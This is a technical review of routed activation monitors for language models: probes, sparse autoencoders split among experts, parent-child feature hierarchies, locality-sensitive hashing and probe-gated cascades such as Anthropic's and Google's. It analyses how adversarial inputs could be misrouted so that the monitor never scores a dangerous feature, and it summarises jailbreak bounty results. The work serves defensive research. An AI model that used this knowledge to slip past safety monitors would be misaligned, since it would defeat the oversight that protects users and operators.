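# Can adversaries evade activation monitors by exploiting their routing?

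## Activation monitors, routing and hashing

An activation monitor is a program that reads a language model's internal state while the model runs and raises an alarm when that state shows signs of danger, for instance a user preparing a cyberattack. Checking for one kind of danger takes almost no computation, but checking for thousands or millions of concepts at every word takes a great deal, so some designs run only part of the monitor on each input. A selection rule chooses which part to run. The rule may be a small trained network (a router), a random hash function, or a first stage that decides whether to run a second stage that needs more computation. A monitor that works in any of these ways is a *routed monitor*, and the general technique is *conditional computation*.

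This saving can cause a *miss*, or false negative. If the router skips the part of the monitor that would have detected a danger in the model's state, the monitor raises no alarm. An adversary might try to cause a miss by writing inputs that the router sends to other parts. No published experiment seems to have tried this on an activation monitor's router, so the evidence has to come from related subjects: approximate search, language models that route internally, and routed interpretability tools.

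### Activations and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an *activation*, a vector (a long list of numbers) that holds what the model has computed so far about the token and the text before it. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has activations of 768 numbers. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model from Meta, has 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers.

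A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest kind is linear. Write x for the activation, w for a list of learned weights of the same length, and b for a learned constant. The probe multiplies each number in x by its weight, adds up the products, adds b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function σ:

p = σ(w · x + b), with an alarm if p > τ

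To train the probe, a developer runs the model on texts labeled harmful or harmless, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The developer chooses the threshold τ separately, and a lower threshold catches more harm but also stops more innocent users.

A conversation has many tokens, so the monitor also needs a rule for combining their scores. The basic version averages them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that rules based on averaging struggle with long inputs. One of their remedies uses the highest token score instead, so that a long harmless document does not dilute the score of a short harmful passage within it. Their findings contributed to probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

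Such simple classifiers work because models tend to represent information in a form that a weighted sum can detect. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running probes inside live inference engines, cites earlier findings that linear probes recover whether a model "believes" a statement, and that a single direction in the activations can reveal a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

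Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes the activations while answering. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B to spot conversations that could lead to serious harm. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Accuracy was still modest. When set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Newer probes do better. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used a classifier with about 350,000 parameters that keeps a running memory of earlier tokens. Calibrated to flag at most 5% of benign conversations, it detected 93.1%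 of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text.

A linear probe on GPT-2 small needs only 768 multiplications per token, so there is no reason to route it. Routing becomes useful when a monitor looks for many things at once, because it lets the monitor skip some of the computation.

### Features and the cost of finding them

A *feature* is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a concept, such as a programming language or a tone of hostility. If the activation points partly along that direction, the concept is present. A model appears to use far more features than its activations have dimensions. The usual explanation, summarised in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024), is that the model stores concepts as directions that are almost at right angles to one another. This arrangement,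 called superposition, leaves room for many more concepts than exact right angles would, but causes some interference between them.

A probe finds a direction for a concept that someone has named and labelled in advance. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, needs no such list, a difference that the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats as the defining one. An SAE is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary by trying to reproduce the activations it receives. The version that matters most for routing is the TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled up to a dictionary of 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. It has two steps:

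z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the activation x and multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc, which has one row for each feature in the dictionary. Each row produces one score. The TopK function keeps the k largest scores, often 32 or 64, and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its score, to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible.

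A developer can turn an SAE into a monitor by raising an alarm when a feature that corresponds to danger has a high enough value in z, or by training a probe on z. Either way, the SAE's own failures can cause the monitor to miss things. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such failure, called absorption, in which a feature for "starts with L" may fail to fire on the word "lion" because a narrower lion feature fires instead. Since even an SAE that computes every feature can miss a concept, a fair test of routing has to count only the misses that routing adds.

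The two steps differ enormously in cost. Take GPT-2 small, with activations of 768 numbers, and a dictionary of 24,576 features, the size that Mudide and colleagues used. The encoder multiplies 768 numbers by weights for each of 24,576 features:

768 × 24,576 = 18,874,368 multiplications per token

The decoder uses only the selected features. With k = 32, that takes 32 × 768 = 24,576 multiplications, about 0.13% of the total. The encoder cannot skip features in this way, because it must compute every score to find the 32 largest. In effect, it runs 24,576 linear probes in parallel and discards all but 32 of the results.

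A monitor with a dictionary of 16 million features on Llama-3.3-70B would need about 131 billion multiplications per token for its encoder alone. The model itself performs roughly 70 billion, about one per parameter, so the monitor would use more compute than the model. Even 16 million features may not be enough. Mudide and colleagues cite an estimate, from work on an SAE with 34 million features, that orders of magnitude more remain to be found.

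Factorising the encoder is an alternative to conditional computation that still scores every feature. Kurochkin and colleagues build each feature's score from two shared intermediate scores, which cuts the encoder's computation by more than 40% while losing less than 1% of explained variance, a measure of how well the SAE reconstructs activations. But reducing computation tenfold or a hundredfold requires skipping most of the dictionary, and a skipped feature has a value of zero in z, the same as an absent feature.

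### Routers and experts

The best-developed way to skip computation comes from the design of language models. A *mixture-of-experts* layer contains several sub-networks, the *experts*, and runs only some of them on any given token. The idea dates from the early 1990s. Noam Shazeer and colleagues made it practical at scale in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), using up to thousands of experts but running only a handful on each example. Many open-weight language models now work this way. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) lists Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of its 128 experts per token in each layer, and GPT-OSS-20B, which runs 4 of 32.

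The *router* makes the choice, and it is usually a very simple component. It holds one list of weights per expert and computes a linear score for each, just as a linear probe does:

s_i = w_i · x + b_i

The softmax function then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The layer runs only the one or few experts with the largest shares and adds up their outputs, weighted by those shares, so the other experts contribute nothing. Some models compute the softmax over all experts and others only over the chosen ones, which changes the weights but not the choice.

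Suppose three experts receive scores of 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0. Softmax converts these to shares of about 51%, 46% and 3%. A router that picks only the top expert runs the first and ignores the second, although they are nearly tied. A change of slightly more than 0.1 in the difference between their scores would reverse the choice. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the choice depends only on which linear score is highest. The router divides the space of activations into regions separated by flat walls. The choice is constant within each region, but a very small change in the activation can switch it abruptly if the activation crosses a wall.

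Training affects where the boundaries between routing regions fall. *RouterInterp* (2026) explains that, without a correction, a mixture-of-experts model tends to collapse onto a few experts and leave the others undertrained, so developers add a penalty that pushes the router towards using all experts equally. A typical router is therefore trained for good average performance and an even load, and neither objective directly penalises sending a rare input to the wrong region. This is tolerable in a language model, where a slightly worse expert usually gives a slightly worse prediction. It is more serious in a monitor if only one expert contains the feature that signals danger. Mudide and colleagues' Switch SAE splits an SAE's dictionary among experts in this way, with a router that picks one.

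### Locality-sensitive hashing

The monitor can also search the dictionary, using the activation as a query. It stores a vector for each feature and needs to find those that point in a similar direction to the query without comparing the query to all of them. *Locality-sensitive hashing*, or LSH, does this with randomly chosen hash functions instead of a trained router. Each hash function assigns vectors to buckets and tends to put nearby vectors in the same one. The search then looks only inside the query's bucket.

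The formal definition uses two distances and two probabilities. Following Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space*, a family of hash functions is (r, cr, p1, p2)-sensitive if a function h, drawn at random from the family, satisfies two conditions:

- if two points are within distance r of each other, h puts them in the same bucket with probability at least p1;
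- if they are at distance cr or more, h puts them in the same bucket with probability at most p2.

Here c is greater than 1 and p1 is greater than p2. A common choice for comparing vectors by direction is the random-hyperplane hash, which *PUFFINN* (2019) describes among other hashes. It draws a random vector a and gives each point x the bit 1 if a · x is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. Two vectors at an angle of θ degrees receive the same bit with probability 1 − θ/180, so r = 18 degrees and cr = 90 degrees give p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.5.

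A single bit distinguishes near vectors from distant ones very weakly, so LSH joins k bits into a longer code, and two vectors share a bucket only if all k bits agree. This excludes distant vectors quickly but also misses some near ones. To recover those, LSH builds L independent tables, each with its own k random bits, and checks the query's bucket in every table. It finds any near neighbour that shares a bucket with the query in at least one table.

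The miss probability follows directly. A neighbour shares the query's bucket in one table with probability p1^k, fails to do so with probability 1 − p1^k, and fails in all L tables with probability

(1 − p1^k)^L

a formula that appears, in other letters, in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019). With p1 = 0.9, k = 10 and L = 10, the first step gives 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349. One table therefore misses with probability 0.651, and ten tables with probability 0.651^10 ≈ 0.014, or about 1.4%. Doubling the tables to 20 brings this down to 0.02%. Doubling the bits to 20 instead raises it to 27%.

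In exchange, the search scores few of the stored vectors. A vector at right angles to the query has just under a 1% chance of sharing the query's bucket in at least one of the ten tables, so out of 24,576 such vectors, the search scores only about 240. Computing the 100 hash bits takes 76,800 multiplications and scoring the candidates takes about 184,000 more, which together are less than 1.5% of the multiplications the full encoder does. *SLIDE* (2019) used the same approach to train neural networks, with hash tables selecting which neurons of a wide layer to compute.

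*Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Andoni, Haris and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard recipe, in which the number of tables for n stored points grows as n^ρ, where ρ = log(1/p1) / log(1/p2). With p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.5, ρ is about 0.15, and 24,576 points need 15 bits and about five tables. The miss probability is then about 32%, which more tables can reduce.

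The figure of 0.9 is optimistic for a monitor, because an activation is a sum of many features and does not lie close to any one of them. If an activation is made up of 32 features of equal strength, all at right angles, each lies about 80 degrees away from it. The chance of agreement on one bit then falls to 0.56, and the ten tables above would miss a given feature about 97% of the time. Reducing the miss rate to 1.4% again would take about 1,500 tables, which would retrieve about three quarters of the dictionary and eliminate the saving. Real features differ in strength, and a dominant one is easier to find, but hashing a feature dictionary has this problem even without an adversary.

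The 1.4% is the probability, over the random draw of the hash functions, of a miss on a query that someone fixed before seeing any answers. Once the tables are built, the hash functions are fixed, so a given query either always misses or always succeeds. Someone who tried unrelated queries against such tables could expect a miss after roughly 70 attempts, and Kapralov and colleagues prove that well-chosen queries can produce one far faster.

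### What the adversary knows and sees

Whether an adversary can exploit a router or a hash depends heavily on what information they have. At one extreme, they have the weights of both the model and the monitor, including the router or the hash functions. They can then run private copies, see which expert each input triggers, and calculate how a small change in an activation shifts the router's scores. The model's weights are easy to get if the model is open-weight, but the adversary also needs the monitor, which the operator would have to publish or someone would have to leak.

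More often an outsider would see only the monitor's verdicts. An *adaptive adversary* chooses each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones, and Andoni and colleagues formalise this as a game. The adversary picks the data to be searched, and the algorithm then makes its random draw in secret. In each of Q rounds, the adversary uses the whole history to choose a query and then receives the answer. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the algorithm's code but not the draw, and wins if any answer is wrong. The answers in this game are items from the data, which reveal more than "allowed" or "blocked" would. A real monitor may reveal even less than those verdicts. *Undercurrent* distinguishes inline probes, which can cut off a response while the model is writing it, from asynchronous probes, which only observe. Users notice at once when an inline probe cuts off a response,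 but they may never learn that an asynchronous probe exists.

An adversary with no access to either weights or verdicts has to prepare inputs in advance without knowing whether they will work. Computer scientists call this adversary *oblivious*, and the usual guarantees for LSH hold only against this kind of adversary. Some tests of monitors come close to this setting. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that people had developed against their language model and estimated that the probe cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, replayed attacks are not adjusted in response to the probe. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Neither result involves a router, so monitors already have trouble with adaptive adversaries even without routing, and how much worse routing makes this is an open question.

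An adversary using any deployed system controls the text and not the activations, however much they know. In the LSH game, a query can be any point in the space, and the attack that Kapralov and colleagues analyse moves a query one coordinate at a time. Text doesn't allow such fine control, because changing a word replaces whole tokens and shifts the activations of everything after them, and many points in activation space may correspond to no text at all. The text must also still say what the adversary needs it to say, or the model will not give the help that the monitor is meant to catch. If the monitor uses the score of its highest-scoring token, the adversary also has to misroute every token that carries the telltale feature strongly.

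## Monitors that compute only part of themselves

In published accounts, the cascade is the only kind of routed monitor used on a commercial language model. In a cascade, a probe that takes little compute selects conversations for a larger classifier to examine. The other designs, which use a trained router, a parent feature or a hash to choose what to compute, are research tools built to study models or speed up training.

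### A dictionary split among experts

The Switch SAE of Mudide and colleagues divides an SAE's dictionary among N smaller SAEs, the experts, and runs one of them on each activation. The router computes the experts' shares in the usual way from its weights W_router, after subtracting a learned offset b_router:

p(x) = softmax(W_router(x − b_router))

Only the expert with the largest share, called i*, encodes and decodes the activation:

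E_i*(x) = W_i*^dec TopK(W_i*^enc x)

x̂ = p_i* E_i*(x − b_pre) + b_pre

Here b_pre is the offset written as b in the earlier TopK SAE formula. The chosen expert works like a TopK SAE with a smaller dictionary.

The factor p_i* in the last line lets gradient-based training adjust the shares. Picking the largest share is a discrete step, which provides no gradient. Multiplying the output by the share makes the output vary smoothly with it, so training raises the share if a larger one would have improved the reconstruction.

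To even out the load, Mudide and colleagues add the penalty

L_aux = N · Σ f_i P_i

where f_i is the fraction of activations in a batch that went to expert i and P_i is the average share that expert i received. With 16 experts and a perfectly even load, every f_i and P_i is 1/16 and the penalty is 1. If every activation goes to one expert with a share close to 1, the penalty is 16. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus α · d · L_aux, where d is the length of the activation and α = 3 is a reasonable default. Both terms are averages over a batch of 8,192 activations. A concept that turns up once in a million tokens is missing from more than 99% of such batches, so it has very little influence on where the router draws its boundaries.

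The main experiments used activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small on about 820 million tokens of web text. In one comparison, each expert had 24,576 features, so a Switch SAE with eight experts had 196,608 features but used roughly as much compute per activation as one ordinary SAE. It reconstructed activations better than a TopK SAE that used the same compute. In a separate scaling test, Switch SAEs often matched the TopK SAE's error with about a tenth of the compute.

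The other comparison fixed the whole dictionary at 24,576 features and divided it into 16 to 128 experts. Mudide and colleagues report up to 128 times fewer operations, which is the number of experts, but the router also requires computation. With 128 experts of 192 features each, encoding takes 192 × 768 = 147,456 multiplications and routing takes 128 × 768 = 98,304, together about one 77th of the full encoder's 18.9 million. More experts would barely help. As Kurochkin and colleagues point out, a routed SAE still computes every feature in the expert it selects, so for M features and N experts the computation is proportional to N + M/N. This is smallest when N is the square root of M, giving a √M/2-fold reduction, or about 78-fold for 24,576 features. For 16 million features, the reduction would be 2,000-fold, with 4,000 experts of 4,000 features each, and the monitor would leave 99.975%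 of its dictionary uncomputed on every token.

At equal width, the Switch SAE consistently reconstructed activations worse than the TopK SAE, although the gap narrowed as dictionaries grew. It mostly beat the ReLU SAE, an older design. Mudide and colleagues suspect that it trails TopK because several experts have to learn the same feature, since concepts occur together in too many combinations for any division of the dictionary to keep each combination within a single expert.

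The reconstruction figures understate how much this matters for a monitor. Suppose one expert holds a feature for malware and another holds the features for French. Both are relevant to a French text about malware, but the router picks only one. If it picks the French expert, and that expert has no malware feature of its own, the malware feature gets no score. The reconstruction may still be fairly good, because the French features account for much of the activation. Mudide and colleagues measured reconstruction error and how well GPT-2 predicts text from the reconstructed activations, but both are averages over ordinary text and don't show how often routing loses a particular rare feature. *Scale SAE*, a variant from *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), runs at least two experts per activation and keeps the strongest features found in any of them.

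### Parent and child features

A Switch SAE's experts are not organised by subject. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) tied the selection to meaning in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Their hierarchical SAE has a top level of broad features, such as "dog", and each broad feature has a small SAE of its own for narrower concepts, such as "corgi" and "greyhound". It processes an activation in four steps:

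1. Score all the top-level features and keep the k highest, as a TopK SAE does.
2. For each of those k parents, project the activation onto a small subspace of s dimensions that belongs to that parent.
3. Score the parent's children within the subspace and keep the highest one.
4. Add up the directions of the surviving parents and children to reconstruct the activation.

The justification is that an activation that encodes "corgi" always encodes "dog" too, so checking for "corgi" is unnecessary when "dog" is absent.

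This saves a lot of computation. With 24,576 parents and 64 children each, the dictionary has about 1.57 million child features, but at k = 32 the SAE scores only 2,048 of them, about 0.13%. If each subspace has four dimensions, a figure chosen for illustration, projecting an activation of 768 numbers for 32 parents takes 32 × 4 × 768 = 98,304 multiplications, and scoring their children takes 32 × 64 × 4 = 8,192. Together, these steps add less than 0.6% to the top level's multiplications.

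Muchane and colleagues trained the design on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, recorded while the model processed Wikipedia text in several languages. With either 16 or 64 children per parent, it reconstructed activations better than an ordinary TopK SAE. One parent responds to mentions of marriage, including the Serbian and Hindi words for it, and has children for divorce and engagement.

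Suppose that on some token the marriage parent has only the 33rd-highest score. Step 1 sets it to zero, and the later steps run only for the 32 parents that remain. The program never projects the activation onto the marriage subspace, so it never computes a score for "divorce", however strongly the activation points that way. This can happen even if the parent's own score doesn't fall, because 32 other parents could score higher by chance in a passage that covers many topics. A monitor that relies on a child feature to detect a narrow danger therefore misses it whenever step 1 drops the parent. If the parent survives step 1 on 90% of the relevant tokens, and the child fires on 95% of those, the monitor finds the danger on 85.5% of the relevant tokens. Step 3 causes further misses because it keeps only one child per parent, even when two are present.

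A parent feature is more likely to be inactive when its child is needed if the two are unrelated in meaning. To encourage related pairs, Muchane and colleagues penalise the reconstruction error of the top level on its own, so that parents represent concepts as well as route. Researchers usually accept two features as parent and child if the parent is active whenever the child is, but Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that unrelated features can pass this test. They found a feature for expressions of time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", that passed as the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active on the political words. If such a pair controlled what a monitor computes, detecting the political feature would depend on the time feature's weak activation, which would be among the first that a TopK step discards.

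Their own design adds a condition to exclude such pairs: the parent's direction must also help to reconstruct the child's concept. It still makes the child depend on the parent,

f*_child(x) = f_child(x) if f*_parent(x) > 0, and 0 otherwise

and because the rule applies at every level, a zero anywhere in the chain sets everything below it to zero. Here, though, the rule works as a mask on feature values. A developer who was willing to pay for the computation could keep the unmasked f_child for monitoring. In the hierarchical SAE of Muchane and colleagues there is no such value to keep.

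### Neurons chosen by hashing

*SLIDE* is the historical precedent for using hashing to choose what to compute. Before training, the program stores every neuron of a layer in hash tables according to its weight vector. It then looks up each input in the tables, computes only the neurons it retrieves, and treats the other neurons' outputs as zero. Because training changes the weights, the program also has to move neurons between buckets during training. On a 44-core processor, SLIDE trained a large recommendation network in one hour, while the standard software took three and a half hours on a V100, then a leading graphics chip.

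Each row of an SAE encoder is a neuron in this sense, so the method would transfer easily. A developer could hash the rows just once, after training. SLIDE also offers a variant suited to finding large products of weights and inputs, and an encoder's scores are such products.

SLIDE's accuracy would not transfer to a monitor so easily. SLIDE acknowledges that LSH needs a very large number of tables to search accurately. It avoids the problem by treating the retrieved neurons as a random sample, for which a single bucket can be enough. That works in training because a neuron left out of one update can take part in a later one, and the errors tend to average out, but a monitor has only one chance at each token. SLIDE also caps the number of neurons per bucket to save memory, so a full bucket may lack a neuron that belongs there.

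No published SAE encoder or activation monitor appears to use hashing, or any other approximate search, to choose which features it computes. Mudide and colleagues mention SLIDE among related methods but use a trained router. Hardware is probably part of the reason, since graphics chips multiply large matrices very efficiently but are much less suited to the scattered memory look-ups that hash tables need. Attacks on LSH are therefore relevant to a monitor that someone could build from existing parts, but not to any monitor known to be in use.

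### Cascades

A cascade's gate is itself a danger detector, and it skips the later stages only when it scores an input as harmless. A Switch SAE's router is trained only to reconstruct activations and spread the load across experts, so it may skip the right expert even on a plainly dangerous input. Accidental misses are therefore less likely in a cascade, but any input that fools the gate evades the whole monitor because the later stages never run on it.

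The best-documented example protects Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the target. A linear probe reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes, and a running average smooths its scores from token to token. If the score stays below a threshold, nothing else happens. If it exceeds the threshold, the whole exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller language model, which reads the text. The final score mixes the two (before the logistic function):

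z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small external 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic also paid people to attack this system and three predecessors. In the table below, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model would.

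| System | Share reaching the larger classifier | Compute, relative to last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate input and output classifiers) | all | 100% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier (reads input and output together) | all | 150% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade with a small language model as gate | about 10% | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 |
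| Cascade with a probe as gate | about 5.5% | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 |

The probe cascade needs about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute. Anthropic puts the total overhead at roughly 1% if the system ran on the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0, a larger model. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets all eight questions answered at that level of detail.

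The savings are certain, but the ranking by robustness is much less so. If the probe cascade were as vulnerable as the cascade before it, 198,000 queries would reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the last generation's rate, they would reveal one or none about 12% of the time. Both figures assume the queries are independent, which is generous because attackers learn as they go. The bounty programme also understates what skilled people can do. Experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks for the cascade with the language-model gate, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

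The effect of the gate is harder still to isolate, because Cunningham and colleagues also switched to a newer version of the larger classifier when they added the gate. The exchange classifier and the cascade that followed it had almost the same rate of vulnerabilities, about 0.009 per thousand queries. This suggests that the gate did little harm, but an improvement in the larger classifier could have hidden a loss at the gate. The counts also don't separate attacks that stayed below the gate's threshold from attacks that the larger classifier examined and passed. They are therefore evidence of how well a whole routed monitor holds up against determined attackers, but not of how hard the routing step is to exploit.

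In the cascade with the language-model gate, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the gate flagged the vast majority of harmful examples from earlier red-teaming. The rest never reached the larger classifier, so the cascade could not catch them. The production system uses the probe's score to decide whether to escalate an input, and also gives that score more than half the weight in the final verdict. An input that lowers the score is therefore less likely to be escalated and, if it is escalated, less likely to be flagged.

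On a fixed set of about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, the errors of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of two text-reading classifiers, so averaging the probe's and the Haiku classifier's outputs is worthwhile. The cascade beat the Haiku classifier alone at a hundredth of its cost. But because the two monitors tend to miss different attacks, the classifier would often have caught the ones that the probe misses, and in a cascade it never receives them.

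In Google's cascade, Kramár and colleagues clear an input when the probe's score is very low, flag it when the score is very high, and consult a language model only for scores in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade called it on about 8% of queries and cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. Its error was slightly lower than Flash's, although the error bars overlap. Sending more queries to Flash eventually made the results worse. The probe was more reliable than Flash on the clearest cases, so skipping the more expensive component does not always increase error.

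A cascade that sends only a probe's uncertain cases to a language model can be vulnerable to attacks that the language model detects better than the probe. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42% of prompts in which another model had disguised a cyberattack request as part of a story, while Gemini Flash missed 21%. The probe did better on a collection of older jailbreaks, missing 2.4% compared with Flash's 8.7%. Some of the disguised requests would score in the middle range and go on to Flash, but Flash would never check those that the probe scored as clearly harmless. The thresholds also depend on how the developer weighs different errors, and here a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues do not say whether Gemini uses the cascade as well as the probes.

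A gate can work without reading activations. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI system in which a fast topic classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology, and a stronger monitor runs only if it does. An attacker would have to disguise the subject to evade that gate, rather than the harm, as with Anthropic's.

### A cascade inside a single probe

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, put the same idea into one classifier, which needs no second language model. Their truncated polynomial classifier starts from a linear probe and adds terms for combinations of the activation's entries. With z now standing for the activation, averaged over all the tokens of a prompt, the score up to degree n is

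s_n = w_0 + z · w_1 + Σ_k Σ_r λ_r^[k] (z · u_r^[k])^k

where k runs from 2 to n and r from 1 to 64, and the λ and u are learned weights. They train one degree at a time and freeze each before adding the next, so that the classifier works at whatever degree it stops. After each degree, the program converts the score to a probability σ(s_n). It stops if the probability is below a threshold τ or above 1 − τ, and otherwise adds the next degree, up to the fifth.

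Suppose τ is 0.1 and the linear part gives a prompt a 5% probability of being harmful. The program clears the prompt without calculating the quadratic term, even if that term would have added 4 to the score and raised the probability to about 74%.

Oldfield and colleagues tested the classifier on WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial, using activations from four open-weight models. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that were harmful. The full polynomial scored higher than the linear probe, by between 0.04 points on Qwen3-30B-A3B and 1.35 points on GPT-OSS-20B. With suitable thresholds, the cascade came close to the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. Stopping early therefore lost little on average, partly because the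 higher terms added little. They helped much more on some categories of harmful prompt, raising accuracy by up to 10% on certain models, so stopping early would lose more accuracy on those categories.

The saving in computation is also small in absolute terms. The linear part takes one product of two vectors, and each further degree takes 64, so the full polynomial needs 257 for a whole prompt. The language model does millions of times more work to read the prompt. An operator worried about adversaries could run every term each time and hardly notice the extra computation. The monitor is a research tool with public code, and no known product uses it.

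### Deployments in late 2026

Some recent systems do not use routing. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built for Reflection AI's Beam model in November 2026 scores every token, with no selection step. They argue that developers pair probes with language models mainly because probes have been less accurate, so they improved the probe. Running it on one additional graphics chip lowered the model's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. A monitor for a single kind of danger evidently does not need a gate if its probe is good enough.

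Anthropic has continued to use probes. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that probe classifiers similar to the Constitutional Classifiers monitor that model for cyber misuse. When Anthropic announced the later Claude Fable 5, it published a detailed list of the cybersecurity requests that its classifiers should block, but did not say whether a probe selects which requests the classifiers examine.

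*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) proposes a cascade for AI agents, with two thresholds for a probe that watches an agent's actions for leaks of confidential data. A score above the low threshold would send the action to a reviewer before it takes effect, and a score above the high threshold would halt the agent. The reviewer should have information that the probe lacks, because in the paper's experiments, checking the same input again added little.

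SAEs are used in production too. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that use SAE features to detect personal data for Rakuten's AI agents. But no published account describes a deployed monitor that splits its dictionary among experts or arranges its features under parent features. Monitors need this structure more as they cover more concepts, and current products cover only a few.

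### What a skipped part leaves behind

When a probe runs but misses an input, it still produces a score. If that score was just under the threshold, the operator can lower the threshold and catch the same input next time. When a Switch SAE skips an expert or a hierarchical SAE drops a parent, the features under it get no score, so changing their thresholds makes no difference. In a cascade, the gate still produces a score and the operator can lower its threshold, though the larger classifier will then run more often. But the larger classifier produces no score for an exchange it doesn't run on, so there is no record of whether it would have flagged the exchange. An operator can discover such a miss only by saving the activations or the text and running the skipped part of the monitor on them later.

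## Three answers to whether routing weakens a monitor

A skipped part of a monitor produces no score, and people disagree about how much this helps an adversary. One view is that routing adds a target that is easier to attack than the features themselves. Another is that routing changes little, because monitors without routers also fail against determined adversaries and because an input that changes the route may spoil the attack. A third is that the weakness exists but can be removed with randomness, redundancy or mathematical guarantees, though these may use up the computation that routing saves.

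Nobody seems to have published an argument for any of these positions about activation monitors, so applying the evidence from search and classifiers to these monitors is an inference.

### The case that routing adds a weakness

A monitor's *recall* is the share of dangerous inputs that it flags. Suppose only one expert contains the feature that reveals a certain danger. The monitor can flag a dangerous input only if the router picks that expert and the expert then detects the feature, so

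recall = (share routed correctly) × (share detected among those routed correctly)

If the router sends 95% of dangerous inputs to the right expert and the expert detects 98% of those, recall is 93.1%. A perfect expert would raise recall only to 95%, because recall cannot exceed the share of dangerous inputs that the router sends to the right expert.

Viola and Jones (2004), writing about finding faces in photographs, gave the general rule that a cascade's detection rate is the product of the rates of its stages. Ten stages that each pass 99% of faces therefore find only about 90% of them.

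Each rate in the product counts only the examples that reach that stage, which makes testing harder. Suppose a developer runs the expert on every dangerous input in a test set, without the router, and it detects 98%. If the router sends 95% of those inputs to the expert, the routed monitor's recall could be anywhere from 93% to 95%. It is 95% if the router misdirects all the inputs that the expert would miss, and 93% if it misdirects none of them.

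All of these figures describe a fixed set of inputs. An adversary who learns what the misrouted 5% have in common can make every input that kind, and the monitor's recall on those inputs is zero. The test-set average therefore sets no lower limit on the monitor's performance under attack.

The operator may also have no way to notice when the router misroutes an attack. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents RouteGuard, a routed safety filter that reads text rather than activations. Its router sends each conversation to one or more of five experts, which cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. Each expert is trained to answer "none" when a conversation contains no violation in its area. The router can also choose a *null route*, which runs no expert. RouteGuard therefore outputs "safe" for a harmless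 conversation, for a cyberattack sent only to the social-risks expert, and for a cyberattack sent to no expert.

Mo and colleagues also measured how much performance depends on the router. They kept the same five experts and replaced their router, a fine-tuned language model, with four simpler ones from earlier research. On a benchmark of human-checked conversations, the F1 score for unsafe content fell from about 91 to between 71 and 82. The drop came entirely from the choice of route. It does not translate directly into lost recall, because F1 counts false alarms as well as misses.

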